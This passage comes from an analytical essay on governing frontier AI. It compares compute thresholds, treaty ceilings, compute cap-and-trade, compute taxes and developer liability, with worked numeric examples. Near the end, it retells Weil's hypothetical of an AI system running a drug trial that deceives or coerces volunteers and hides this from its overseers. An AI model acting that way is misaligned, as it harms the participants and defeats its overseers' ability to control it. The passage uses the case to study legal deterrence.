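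The effect would be brief for companies at the frontier. Heim and Koessler report that the compute used in large training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and at that rate it increases by 19% in less than seven weeks. A company whose models stay near the compute threshold for years has more reason to arrange its training around it.

Trimming a training run produces a slightly weaker model, but it would be worse if the developer made up the difference with compute that the law didn't count. Heim and Koessler want to count only pre-training, the main training run, because scaling laws describe that stage and because many other companies may fine-tune the same model later. They also note that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training. But they cite estimates that fine-tuning and other later improvements can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training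 compute would. Under their definition, a developer could stop pre-training at 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP and still finish with the equivalent of 4.5 × 10^26 or more.

They propose setting the threshold lower, perhaps by a factor of ten, to leave room for such improvements. Instead of lowering the threshold, the EU and California also count compute from later stages, which makes evasion harder but the bookkeeping more complicated. California's approach looks better now than it did in 2024 because developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning after the main training run.

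A compute threshold has no further effect on how much compute a developer uses once a training run is far above it, because a run of 10^28 FLOP brings the same legal duties as a run of 1.2 × 10^26. If the developer of the larger model takes more care, the extra care has to come from the duties themselves, such as a test whose results a regulator can act on. A law could add higher thresholds with heavier duties at each, but Heim and Koessler would rather base later regulatory steps on what the model can do.

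### Two places to put the line

Lowering the compute threshold creates more paperwork for harmless models but leaves fewer dangerous ones unexamined. To compare these effects using invented numbers, suppose developers release 15 models a year above 10^26 FLOP and another 45 between 10^25 and 10^26. Suppose also that the full set of duties costs $2 million per model, that one in 1,000 of the smaller models could cause a catastrophe, and that the full duties would reveal the danger.

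A regulator could also give each of the smaller models a quick $100,000 screening, then apply the full duties to one in ten of them. Assume this process finds four out of five dangerous models.

| Rule | Compliance cost per year | Dangerous smaller models missed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Full duties above 10^26 | $30 million | 0.045 |
| Full duties above 10^25 | $120 million | 0 |
| Full duties above 10^26, screening from 10^25 | $43.5 million | 0.009 |

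Lowering the threshold for full duties to 10^25 costs an extra $90 million a year and catches one more dangerous model about every 22 years, or $2 billion for each one found. Screening costs an extra $13.5 million a year, or $375 million for each one found. If finding a dangerous model prevents the harm one time in four, the lower threshold pays for itself when the average catastrophe does more than $8 billion of damage, and screening pays for itself when the average is more than $1.5 billion.

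A catastrophe as California defines it can do far more damage than either amount, so either policy could be worthwhile. The result depends heavily on the one-in-1,000 figure, and nobody knows the true figure. If it were one in 10,000, the damage would have to be ten times as large to justify the same cost.

The example also leaves out how the relative cost differs between companies. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, $2 million adds 3% to the cost of the chip time for a 10^26 run, but 29% for a 10^25 run. Combining a low threshold with heavy duties is therefore proportionally most expensive for the companies least likely to have built something dangerous, which is a good reason to combine a low threshold with light duties or a revenue test instead.

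### Fixed and moving lines

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. According to Heim and Koessler, as of July 2024 developers had officially reported only one model available in the EU as above 10^25 FLOP, and outside estimates put a few more above that level. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it worldwide.

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast that the total would reach between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, with 45 to 148 models above 10^26. They gave these ranges a 90% chance of being right. Developers would need to add about 21 models a year to Epoch AI's count to reach the bottom of the first range and about 79 a year to reach the top. In either case, a regulator that based its staffing on the 2024 figures would be badly understaffed.

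The alternative is a relative threshold, which moves with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was that 14 to 16 models a year would exceed a threshold set at one-tenth of the largest run's compute through 2028, a much steadier workload for regulators. But a relative threshold can release a model from scrutiny only because a competitor has trained a bigger one. Developers would also find it harder to plan, since the threshold would depend on a rival's run they might not know about. Heim and Koessler say regulators should be able to adjust even a relative threshold as they learn more about which models are risky.

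It isn't obvious whether a regulator should raise or lower the compute threshold over time. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because a given capability then takes less compute. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) goes further and questions whether definitions based on FLOP can last. But the same progress lets startups and academics build powerful models, so a lower threshold would bring more of these developers under regulation. A regulator could also raise the threshold if tests show that models just above it are harmless, or if society gets better at dealing with attacks. Heim and Koessler expect a precautionary threshold to rise as understanding improves.

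The AI Act lists "increased hardware efficiency" among the reasons to change its compute threshold, which Heim and Koessler think may reflect a confusion. Cheaper chips let more people afford to train a model with 10^25 FLOP, but they don't make that model more dangerous.

Who can change the compute threshold differs from law to law. The European Commission can change the EU threshold itself, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. In California, the Department of Technology will review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. While California was preparing its policy, LawAI, a legal research institute, warned that updating clauses tend to drop out of bills unless someone champions them. It cited SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, as having almost no provision for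 updates.

### Is 10^25 still the frontier?

The choice of compute threshold became a political dispute in October 2026, when a draft federal bill by Anthropic leaked. In a framework published that June, Anthropic (2026) had proposed duties for developers of models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it called that law's threshold "an acceptable starting point" but warned that it might miss some powerful models.

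David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, asked on X whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he returned to the subject on November 30, arguing that large laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than their smaller rivals. Leading models now take about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

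Sacks is right that the frontier has moved. At fourfold growth a year, the largest training runs become 100 times bigger in a little over three years. In 2024, Heim and Koessler placed frontier models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP and described a threshold between 10^24 and 10^25 as very cautious. By that standard, an unchanged threshold of 10^25 is now extremely cautious. They also argue that the EU's threshold should keep up with the frontier, because the AI Act defines the capabilities it covers by comparison with the most advanced models.

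But a model can be far from the frontier and still be dangerous. A developer that uses 10^25 FLOP today can probably get a more capable model than the developers who first used that much in 2023, because its algorithms are better. If the purpose of the threshold is to find models that could help someone build a biological weapon, the size of the largest model matters less than how much compute that ability requires. Anthropic's framework says this amount may fall over time, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. It also calls for a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year.

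Sacks's concern about startups depends on whether the law includes a second condition. The framework covers a developer only if it also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, describing the draft bill as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language. If the law included the second condition, it would impose no duties on a startup with $50 million in revenue and $100 million in research spending, however much compute the startup used.

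Safety advocates disliked the draft for nearly the opposite reason. They thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

The financial test that protects startups can also exempt the developer of a dangerous model. A laboratory with no revenue and a $900 million research budget could pay for several training runs of 10^26 FLOP at Heim and Koessler's prices, yet fall outside Anthropic's framework. Under SB 53, it would at least have to publish information about its models and report serious incidents.

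## The case for limiting or pricing compute itself

Some researchers want governments to go further than setting a compute threshold. They would ban training runs above a certain size, limit how much compute the world produces, or make compute expensive enough that developers use less of it.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) choose to limit compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and waiting for test results could be too late. They would otherwise prefer to limit what models can do. If a finished model can cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments have to control the chips that run models as well as those that train them, which Scher and colleagues expect to require much more invasive measures.

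### Fixed ceilings

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to postpone superintelligence until someone knows how to make it safe. Under their draft agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would postpone it for as long as necessary, perhaps decades. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to submit their training code and data for review and get approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no approval.

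Developers have already published the weights of many models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and nobody can take them back. The draft therefore lets people keep using these models but separately bans training them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

Leading models now take around 10^27 FLOP to train, a thousand times the main ceiling. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, also exceeded it, at about 3 × 10^24. The agreement would therefore end frontier training. Scher and colleagues point out that arms treaties have set limits below existing levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

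A limit on chips backs up the limit on calculations. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s can do at most 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, so they need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. They chose a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, which they believe is safe with 2025's algorithms and which leaves some margin for better ones. But they also cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold every year. After four years at that rate, a run at the ceiling would achieve what takes 8 × 10^25 FLOP today. To keep the same capabilities out of reach, the coalition would have to lower the ceiling to about 1.2 × 10^22, barely above the level at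 which monitoring starts. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold on its own.

The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues call this "normally a bad idea", but they think better algorithms alone would otherwise keep raising capabilities. This weakens the case for a ceiling as a simple policy. Compute is easy to define and count, but a permanent ceiling also depends on restricting ideas, which are hard to define or count.

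The coalition can revise the numbers. The head of its technical body may change them at once if delay would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both accept it. Either government could therefore block a lasting reduction, and the same ceiling would then allow more capable models as algorithms improved. The technical body may also authorise larger runs for purposes such as self-driving cars, medicine and safety tests.

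Other proposals set the ceiling at very different levels. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafts a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing from treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Only four include numbers: those of Scher and colleagues, Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and the physicist Anthony Aguirre.

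| Proposal | Training banned above | Licence or monitoring above | Speed banned above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | – |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s |

The bans' ceilings differ by a factor of 1,000. A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would roughly freeze the largest training runs at their present size, while the two lower ceilings would undo several years of growth. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Aguirre also limits the computing speed used to run a model to 10^20 FLOP/s, about what 100,000 H100s can do at full speed. A trained system can get more done with more compute, which none of the other columns covers. Aguirre also counts a large model's training compute towards any smaller model that learns from its output, so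 a developer couldn't avoid the ceiling by copying a large model into a small one.

His ceiling could start without a treaty. In his example, the US government asks companies to stop any new run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The request covers companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use chips made there, so it reaches many foreign developers too.

### A cap that grows

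A government could also let compute grow on a schedule. The AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*, recommends this in *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments follow a plan called Plan A and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The participating countries cap their production of compute and robots, and let it grow about fourfold a year. Companies need permits, which they can trade. By 2032 the American cap is 5 billion H100-equivalents and 80 million robots, and demand is so strong that a permit for one robot costs around $200,000.

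Production would grow about as fast as large training runs have so far, which would multiply it by 1,024 in five years. The cap still has an effect in the scenario because companies want to expand even faster. In their summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, Rodriguez and Cox describe an economy growing by about 85% a year in 2032–33, with cap-and-trade holding growth to one doubling a year.

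Plan A's cap therefore mainly limits how many AI systems and robots there are, and how quickly society has to adjust to them. It does much less to limit how capable a single system can be. To limit capability, the plan relies on slower algorithmic progress and on a pause in the mid-2030s, when AI can outperform top human experts.

Tom Davidson, who researches how quickly AI could advance, worries that if the agreement breaks down after years of such growth, governments would race towards superintelligence with an enormous stock of chips. Capabilities could then rise faster than if there had never been an agreement. A low fixed ceiling on training, such as MIRI's, doesn't remove this danger either, because it lets countries keep their chips for running existing models.

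In the discussion under AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter preferred to restrict the supply of compute heavily, which would also slow algorithmic progress, and thought this could often gain 15 to 30 years. Another objected that researchers who publish freely might find a way to get superhuman ability out of modest hardware. A third estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale compute. These numbers are guesses, but if the last one is roughly right, a limit on compute slows research as well, and MIRI's restrictions on ideas become less necessary.

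Consumer hardware could become a way around the cap. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that if production of this hardware doubled or grew tenfold, one buyer might collect a dangerous amount without attracting attention. If production seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, Plan A would extend cap-and-trade to consumer chips, require designs that can't train AI, or both.

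### Who gets the permits

A cap fixes the total, but someone has to decide who starts with the permits. *AI Cap-and-Trade* proposes tradable allowances for inference compute, to save energy and help smaller companies compete, and describes two ways of giving them away. Under grandfathering, a company receives a fraction of what it used in the past:

allowance = γ × past use

If γ is 0.9, a company that used 100 units gets 90. This favours established companies, which in AI are also the ones at the frontier.

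Under benchmarking, a company receives allowances in proportion to its output, at a rate based on how much an efficient company would need. Efficient companies have some left over to sell. But a company that doubles its output also doubles its allowances, so benchmarking by itself doesn't cap the total number of allowances. It may therefore be acceptable for reducing the energy used per answer, but not for limiting how much compute exists.

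A government can instead auction the permits and spend the money. In Plan A, the proceeds pay for a citizens' dividend, which matters because only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) survey compute and robot permits purely as ways to reduce inequality. They expect the owners of compute and robots to collect a growing share of income once AI can do every essential task. As with a compute tax, a government that needs the revenue may not choose the safest level, which here means the safest number of permits.

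### When trade does harm

Trade moves compute to whoever values it most, and this costs nobody else anything when harm depends only on the total.

Who uses the compute may also matter. In *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* (2002), the economist Roberton Williams extended Weitzman's comparison of prices and quantities to tradable quotas and showed that fixed quotas can do better than tradable ones.

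Suppose each unit of compute causes expected harm of 30 at a careless developer and 10 at a careful one. The government sets their quotas so that the last unit is worth 30 to the careless developer and 10 to the careful one. Each further unit is worth 2 less than the one before. If they can trade quotas, the careless developer buys five units, at which point the last unit is worth 20 to each of them. The five units are worth 125 to the buyer and 75 to the seller, so the companies gain 50 between them. But expected harm rises by 150 at the buyer and falls by only 50 at the seller, a net increase of 100. Society therefore ends up 50 worse off than with fixed quotas, even though total compute hasn't changed.

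Trade between two equally careful developers can also do harm if it concentrates compute with one of them. Suppose each unit of compute turns out to be worth 8 more than expected to one developer. It buys two units from the other, and together they gain 8. Suppose also that the harm from a developer's next unit rises by b with each unit it already uses. The trade then adds 4b of harm. If b is 1, society gains 4, but if b is 6, it loses 16. Trade is worthwhile here only if b is below 2, the amount by which the value of a developer's next unit falls with each unit it already uses. This is Weitzman's comparison of slopes again, applied to each developer separately.

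Buying up permits therefore carries the same danger as saving them for years, because one developer could use them all on a single training run. A government could prevent this and keep most of the benefit of trade by also limiting the size of any single run. A size limit wouldn't help with the careless developer, whose compute is more dangerous at any size. The government could instead set an exchange rate that requires three permits per unit of compute from the careless developer and one from the careful developer. At a price of 10 per permit, their last units would cost 30 and 10, which matches the harm, and neither would have a reason to trade away from the original quotas.

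### Permits weighted by risk

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes a cap-and-trade system for compute. A regulator would use compute thresholds and signs of capability to identify high-stakes training runs, then cap the total compute for those runs over a given period. Developers would buy and trade permits. Independent evaluations would help set a risk multiplier for each developer, so one with strong safeguards and little potential for misuse would need fewer permits for the same amount of compute.

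Christoph gives no figures, so suppose a permit covers 10^24 FLOP at a multiplier of 1. A developer plans a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP and has a multiplier of 1.5 because outside testers found its security weak, so it needs 200 × 1.5 = 300 permits. If it improves its security and its safeguards against misuse, and a new evaluation lowers the multiplier to 0.8, it needs only 160. At $1 million per permit, it saves $140 million, so it will make the improvements if they cost, say, $60 million.

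The incentive depends on the price of permits, because the same improvements no longer pay for themselves if permits cost less than about $430,000 each. Christoph notes that the European Union's carbon market had this problem early on, when governments issued too many permits and the price crashed. Governments later tightened the cap, and emissions covered by the scheme have since fallen by about 47%.

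Risk weights also make the cap limit estimated risk instead of total compute. The developer in the example frees 140 permits, which a company with a multiplier of 1 could use for another 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Total compute would then rise by 70% under the same cap. That is fine if the multipliers are right. But if the evaluators were fooled and the first developer is as dangerous as before, total risk is 440 units instead of 300. An error in a single evaluation therefore also lets other companies use more compute.

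Timing is another difficulty, because a developer needs permits before training, when nobody can yet test the model. The regulator could base the multiplier on the company's safeguards and earlier models, or start with a high multiplier and return some permits after good test results. *AI Cap-and-Trade* suggests a similar scheme with money, in which a developer pays a deposit and gets it back with interest if its model causes no safety problems for a set period.

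Christoph accepts that "compute is not harm" and that developers might split up their work to stay below the threshold. He would use random audits and rising penalties to make compliance cheaper than evasion. Auction revenue would help poorer countries build their own capacity to audit and evaluate. He compares the system to banking rules, which require more capital for riskier assets and involve a similar trade-off between what regulators can measure and what banks can game.

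### Does dearer compute make developers safer?

A tax or a tight cap raises the price of compute for safety work as well as for everything else. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study what this does to developers racing each other. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning the race is its share of everyone's total performance. The winner collects a prize unless there is a disaster, in which case every developer pays a cost. Compute turns into performance and safety as follows:

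performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety here means the odds that a developer does not cause a disaster, so a value of 4 means four-to-one odds, or an 80% chance of avoiding one. The exponents α and β describe how quickly safety and performance improve with compute, while A and B describe how productive the developer is at each. The most important number is θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If θ is 2, a 1% rise in performance lowers safety by about 2% unless the developer spends more on safety.

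Suppose compute becomes cheaper and a developer doubles both uses of it. Putting the first equation into the second shows that safety is multiplied by:

2^(α − θβ)

If θ is greater than α/β, the exponent is negative and extra compute makes the developer less safe. With α and β both at 0.5, the threshold is θ = 1. If the odds of avoiding disaster start at four to one, doubling all compute lowers the chance of avoiding it from 80% to 74% when θ is 2, and raises it to 83% when θ is 0.5.

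A real developer would also change how it divides its compute in response to its rivals. Jensen and colleagues solved the model numerically with this included and found the same dividing line for identical developers. More expensive compute raises safety if θ is greater than α/β and lowers it if θ is smaller. The case for a tax is therefore strongest if powerful systems are much harder to make safe than weak ones, as many of its supporters believe. A tax could do harm if safety research benefits more from compute than performance does. Jensen and colleagues found some evidence that safety improves with compute on certain tests, but far less research on this than on how compute affects performance.

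The results become less predictable when developers pay different prices. A small subsidy to one developer can make everyone less safe, because its rival neglects safety to keep up. If the subsidy is very large, the rival can no longer compete, so the favoured developer can spend on safety without worrying about the race, and the chance of disaster approaches zero.

Subsidising the more careful developer doesn't reliably help. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising a developer that thinks safety is difficult works better than subsidising a rival that thinks it is trivially easy. But when their beliefs are closer, subsidising the less careful one can do more good, because the careful developer is less willing to cut corners when it falls behind. A government that exempted a trusted laboratory from a compute tax would face the same problem, since an exemption works like a subsidy.

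These findings come from testing many combinations of numbers, and Jensen and colleagues do not present them as mathematical proofs. Developers in the model cannot enter or fully leave the race, so a tax can't cause any of them to drop out, which is part of what a tax is meant to do. The prize is also fixed, and if developers value better performance for its own sake, even a huge subsidy might not make them choose safety. Relaxing either assumption could change the effect of a high tax, but the model shows why a higher price for compute does not automatically reduce risk.

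A price that depends on the developer's behaviour avoids much of this uncertainty. Jensen says in *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, his summary of the work, that simply changing prices does not look especially promising, and that a discount for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better. Christoph's risk multiplier is one way to give such a discount.

### When the owner will pay

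A fixed-rate tax cannot stop a training run whose owner is willing to pay it. At $1 per 10^18 FLOP, the tax on a run of 10^27 FLOP would be $1 billion. A company that expects to win a market worth hundreds of billions will pay that, and a state laboratory would be paying its own government.

A company's willingness to pay a tax on computing power is weak evidence that its training run should go ahead. In the textbook argument, if the tax equals the expected harm, a company that pays it must expect the model to be worth more than the harm. But nobody knows the expected harm well enough to set the rate, and a run can be worth much more to its owner than to society. In a race, much of the owner's gain may be business that a rival would otherwise have won, so each company will pay a great deal to be first, even if its customers would barely notice which one it was.

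A better reply is to make the rate rise with the size of the run. In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, Mowshowitz suggests a tax on training that grows faster than the compute, data and model size involved. Suppose the tax is $100 million for a run of 10^26 FLOP and grows with the square of the compute:

| Training run | Tax at a fixed rate | Tax that grows with the square |
|---|---|---|
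| 10^26 FLOP | $100 million | $100 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| 10^28 FLOP | $10 billion | $1 trillion |

No company could afford the last of these, so at that size the tax works as a ban. It also gives developers a reason to train several smaller models. The tax on ten runs of 10^26 FLOP is $1 billion in total, a tenth of the tax on one run of 10^27. That is the intended effect if the danger comes mainly from the largest models, but a developer that could combine the smaller models into one powerful system would avoid most of the tax.

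Mowshowitz argues that a proposed tax on each request a program sends to a language model could increase the danger. The proposal was meant to discourage people from running models in a loop without supervision. If every request is taxed the same amount, users want each one to achieve as much as possible, which favours the most powerful model available. A tax on training pushes people towards smaller models instead. He would accept an additional tax on use if it were proportional to compute. This use tax matters more now that developers use so much more compute to run models.

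He also doubts that tax offices can act in time. A bill that arrives months after a dangerous system starts running is no protection. A government could demand payment before a training run starts, and these runs are large enough that it has a chance of noticing one. Tax havens are a harder problem. A country that refuses to collect the tax could attract the runs that others are trying to discourage, and the higher the tax, the more it stands to gain. Fixed ceilings have the same weakness, which is why Scher and colleagues want their agreement to cover every country and would enforce it even against those that never sign.

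## The case for making developers pay for harm

To set the right tax on compute, a government has to estimate the expected harm in advance. Under liability, developers pay only for harm that happens, and a court works out the amount afterwards. The government therefore needs no such estimate, as Shavell (2011) points out in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*. If developers expect to pay for harm, they have a reason to prevent it.

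In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that liability should be the main instrument for governing frontier AI. He contrasts AI with carbon emissions, which suit a tax because economists can estimate the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide fairly well, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. With AI, nobody can say how much one decision in a laboratory adds to the risk, but if a model attacks a hospital's computers, investigators have a reasonable chance of tracing the attack to the model's developer.

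Weil's second argument is that developers understand their models better than any government agency does. A developer that expects to pay for harm can test for longer, restrict access, or wait six months for better safety tools, and any precaution that works will reduce the damages it expects to pay. A regulator can make companies adopt established practices, but Weil doubts that it can make them look for new ones. He considers this a serious gap because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe.

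Liability also doesn't require people to agree beforehand on how dangerous AI is, as Weil argues in a post for the Institute for Law & AI. And it can cover a dangerous model that a compute threshold would miss because the model took very little compute to train.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a developer pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. American courts apply negligence to most activities and reserve strict liability for a few, including some they consider abnormally dangerous, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger.

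In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that negligence is too narrow, using a car accident as an example. The court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver needed such a large car. Weil expects courts in AI cases to ask whether the developer ran the usual tests, but not whether it should have released the model at all. A developer that ran those tests would then escape liability even if they were inadequate.

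In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ketan Ramakrishnan replies that a court can treat the release itself as careless if the remaining risk is unreasonably large. He accepts that courts sometimes refuse to consider such claims, partly because they doubt they are competent to judge them.

Courts are unlikely to extend strict liability to AI quickly. They rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and they usually don't apply the rule to manufacturers once a dangerous object has left their hands. A legislature could extend it. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) describes a model bill that would make developers strictly liable if a model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, does at least $1 billion of property damage, or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. A developer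 that publishes a model's weights would also be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophic harm from modified versions.

The bill covers only general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and the developers of those models pay if their models cause harm. Using a compute threshold avoids a difficulty that Ramakrishnan sees in tying strict liability to dangerous capabilities. A court would have to draw a line somewhere between a model that can attack a power grid by itself and one that finds mistakes in simple code. But if a model trained with less compute killed 100 people, the new rule would not apply, and the victims would have to rely on existing law.

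### Shavell's four factors

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, compares liability with safety regulation using four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the company can pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

Developers' knowledge of the risks is mostly a reason to favor liability, as Weil argues, but they don't know everything that matters. An intelligence agency, for example, may know much more about who is trying to build a biological weapon. Liability can also discourage developers from investigating dangers, because victims can later use a company's written findings in court. Ramakrishnan finds this especially troubling in AI, because society relies on developers to discover the risks.

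Lawsuits can reveal some of this information. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into a week before releasing the model he used. The case concerns one death, but rushed testing could also leave a catastrophic danger undiscovered. Ramakrishnan notes that plaintiffs have more reason to look for such evidence if they must prove negligence than under strict liability, where they can win without it.

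The second factor, ability to pay, is the biggest problem for AI liability because the damage from a catastrophe can far exceed what any developer is worth.

Developers might also avoid being sued. A victim has to connect the harm to a particular company, and someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that AI was involved. Governments would investigate a catastrophe much more thoroughly, but investigators can't tell from a virus which model helped design it, and the developer might be in a country that ignores foreign court rulings.

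If victims have only a one in four chance of winning, $10 billion of harm costs the developer $2.5 billion on average. Courts could multiply damages by four to make up for this, but the developer would then need four times as much money to pay them. In a later paper, Shavell suggests using a tax to fill the gap. A tax on compute could do this, but the government would again have to estimate the expected harm.

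Liability costs less to administer than regulation because a court examines a company's conduct only after harm occurs. Shavell shows this for negligence in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*. Suppose a regulator would examine 60 models a year at $1 million each, while under liability one model a year would cause a lawsuit that costs $20 million. Liability would save $40 million a year. That saving would matter for minor accidents, but it is very small compared with the cost of a catastrophe.

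Shavell concluded that liability suits typical accidents and that serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct regulation. An AI catastrophe looks more like a case for direct regulation, unless the law can overcome the developer's inability to pay.

### Harm too large to pay for

Economists call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages a court could award. The threat of a lawsuit then has less effect on how much it spends on safety, as an example from Ramakrishnan shows. A developer has $5 billion in assets and might cause a disaster that does $200 billion of damage. With no special precautions, the chance of disaster is 2%. It can choose one of three safety programs:

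| Safety program | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected total cost to society | Expected cost to developer under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive program is best for society, but the basic one is cheapest for the developer. Moving from basic to advanced costs another $40 million and prevents $1 billion of expected damage. But it saves the developer only $25 million in expected liability, because the developer cannot lose more than $5 billion.

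Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better here. If a court would accept the advanced program as reasonable care, the developer pays $50 million for the program and nothing after a disaster. That is cheaper than the basic program, which costs $60 million including expected liability. But if the court would accept only the comprehensive program, the developer has to spend $200 million to escape liability, so it will choose the basic program and risk bankruptcy. Negligence can therefore make a judgment-proof company take more care than strict liability can, but in this example only a direct requirement produces the best result.

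A company that has already caused a disaster may become even more reckless. If it expects a court to bankrupt it, it has little left to lose from a second disaster, so it may race ahead in the hope of earning enough to survive. Ramakrishnan calls this a gamble for resurrection.

After the worst catastrophes, there may be no court, or no surviving victim to sue. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, thinks most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes so extreme that compensation would be impossible. The Future of Life Institute's bill doesn't solve this problem, because it applies only once catastrophic harm has occurred. It could deter a large company from causing $2 billion of damage, but it gives the same company no more reason to avoid causing $5 trillion of damage than $1 trillion.

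### Damages for near misses

Weil proposes making developers pay for a possible catastrophe when a smaller, related accident happens. Courts normally award compensatory damages, which cover the victim's loss. They can sometimes add punitive damages, and Weil wants these to reflect how much worse the accident could have been.

Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million. Suppose the same flaw also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a smaller accident. If a court would award $10 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, the expected cost to the developer is also $100 million. The general formula is:

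punitive damages = catastrophic harm × (chance of catastrophe ÷ chance of smaller accident)

Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. When it can't find enough volunteers honestly, it deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. The drug seriously harms 100 participants, causing $100,000 of damage to each and $10 million in total. A jury decides that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million.

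That award is large enough only if an accident of this kind was almost certain to happen. If the chance was one in ten, the developer would expect to pay only $200 million for a risk worth $2 billion. The formula would then require punitive damages of $20 billion.

American law makes such awards hard to obtain. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which victims could rarely prove in AI cases. Weil thinks courts or legislatures could drop this requirement. Judges also apply constitutional limits to the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, and in the clinical trial that ratio is 200 to 1. A state legislature can't remove a constitutional limit, though Weil points to some precedents for high ratios.

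A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen. Weil replies that a regulator needs such an estimate too, at least implicitly, and has to make it earlier with less evidence. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he adds that large jury errors are tolerable as long as they don't lean in one direction, because developers respond to the average award they expect.

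Even if jury errors average out, they weaken a developer's incentive to avoid harm when it can't pay the highest awards. Suppose the right award is $10 billion, but juries are equally likely to choose $1 billion or $19 billion. The average award is correct, but a company that can pay at most $10 billion expects to pay only $5.5 billion.

### Will there be enough warnings?

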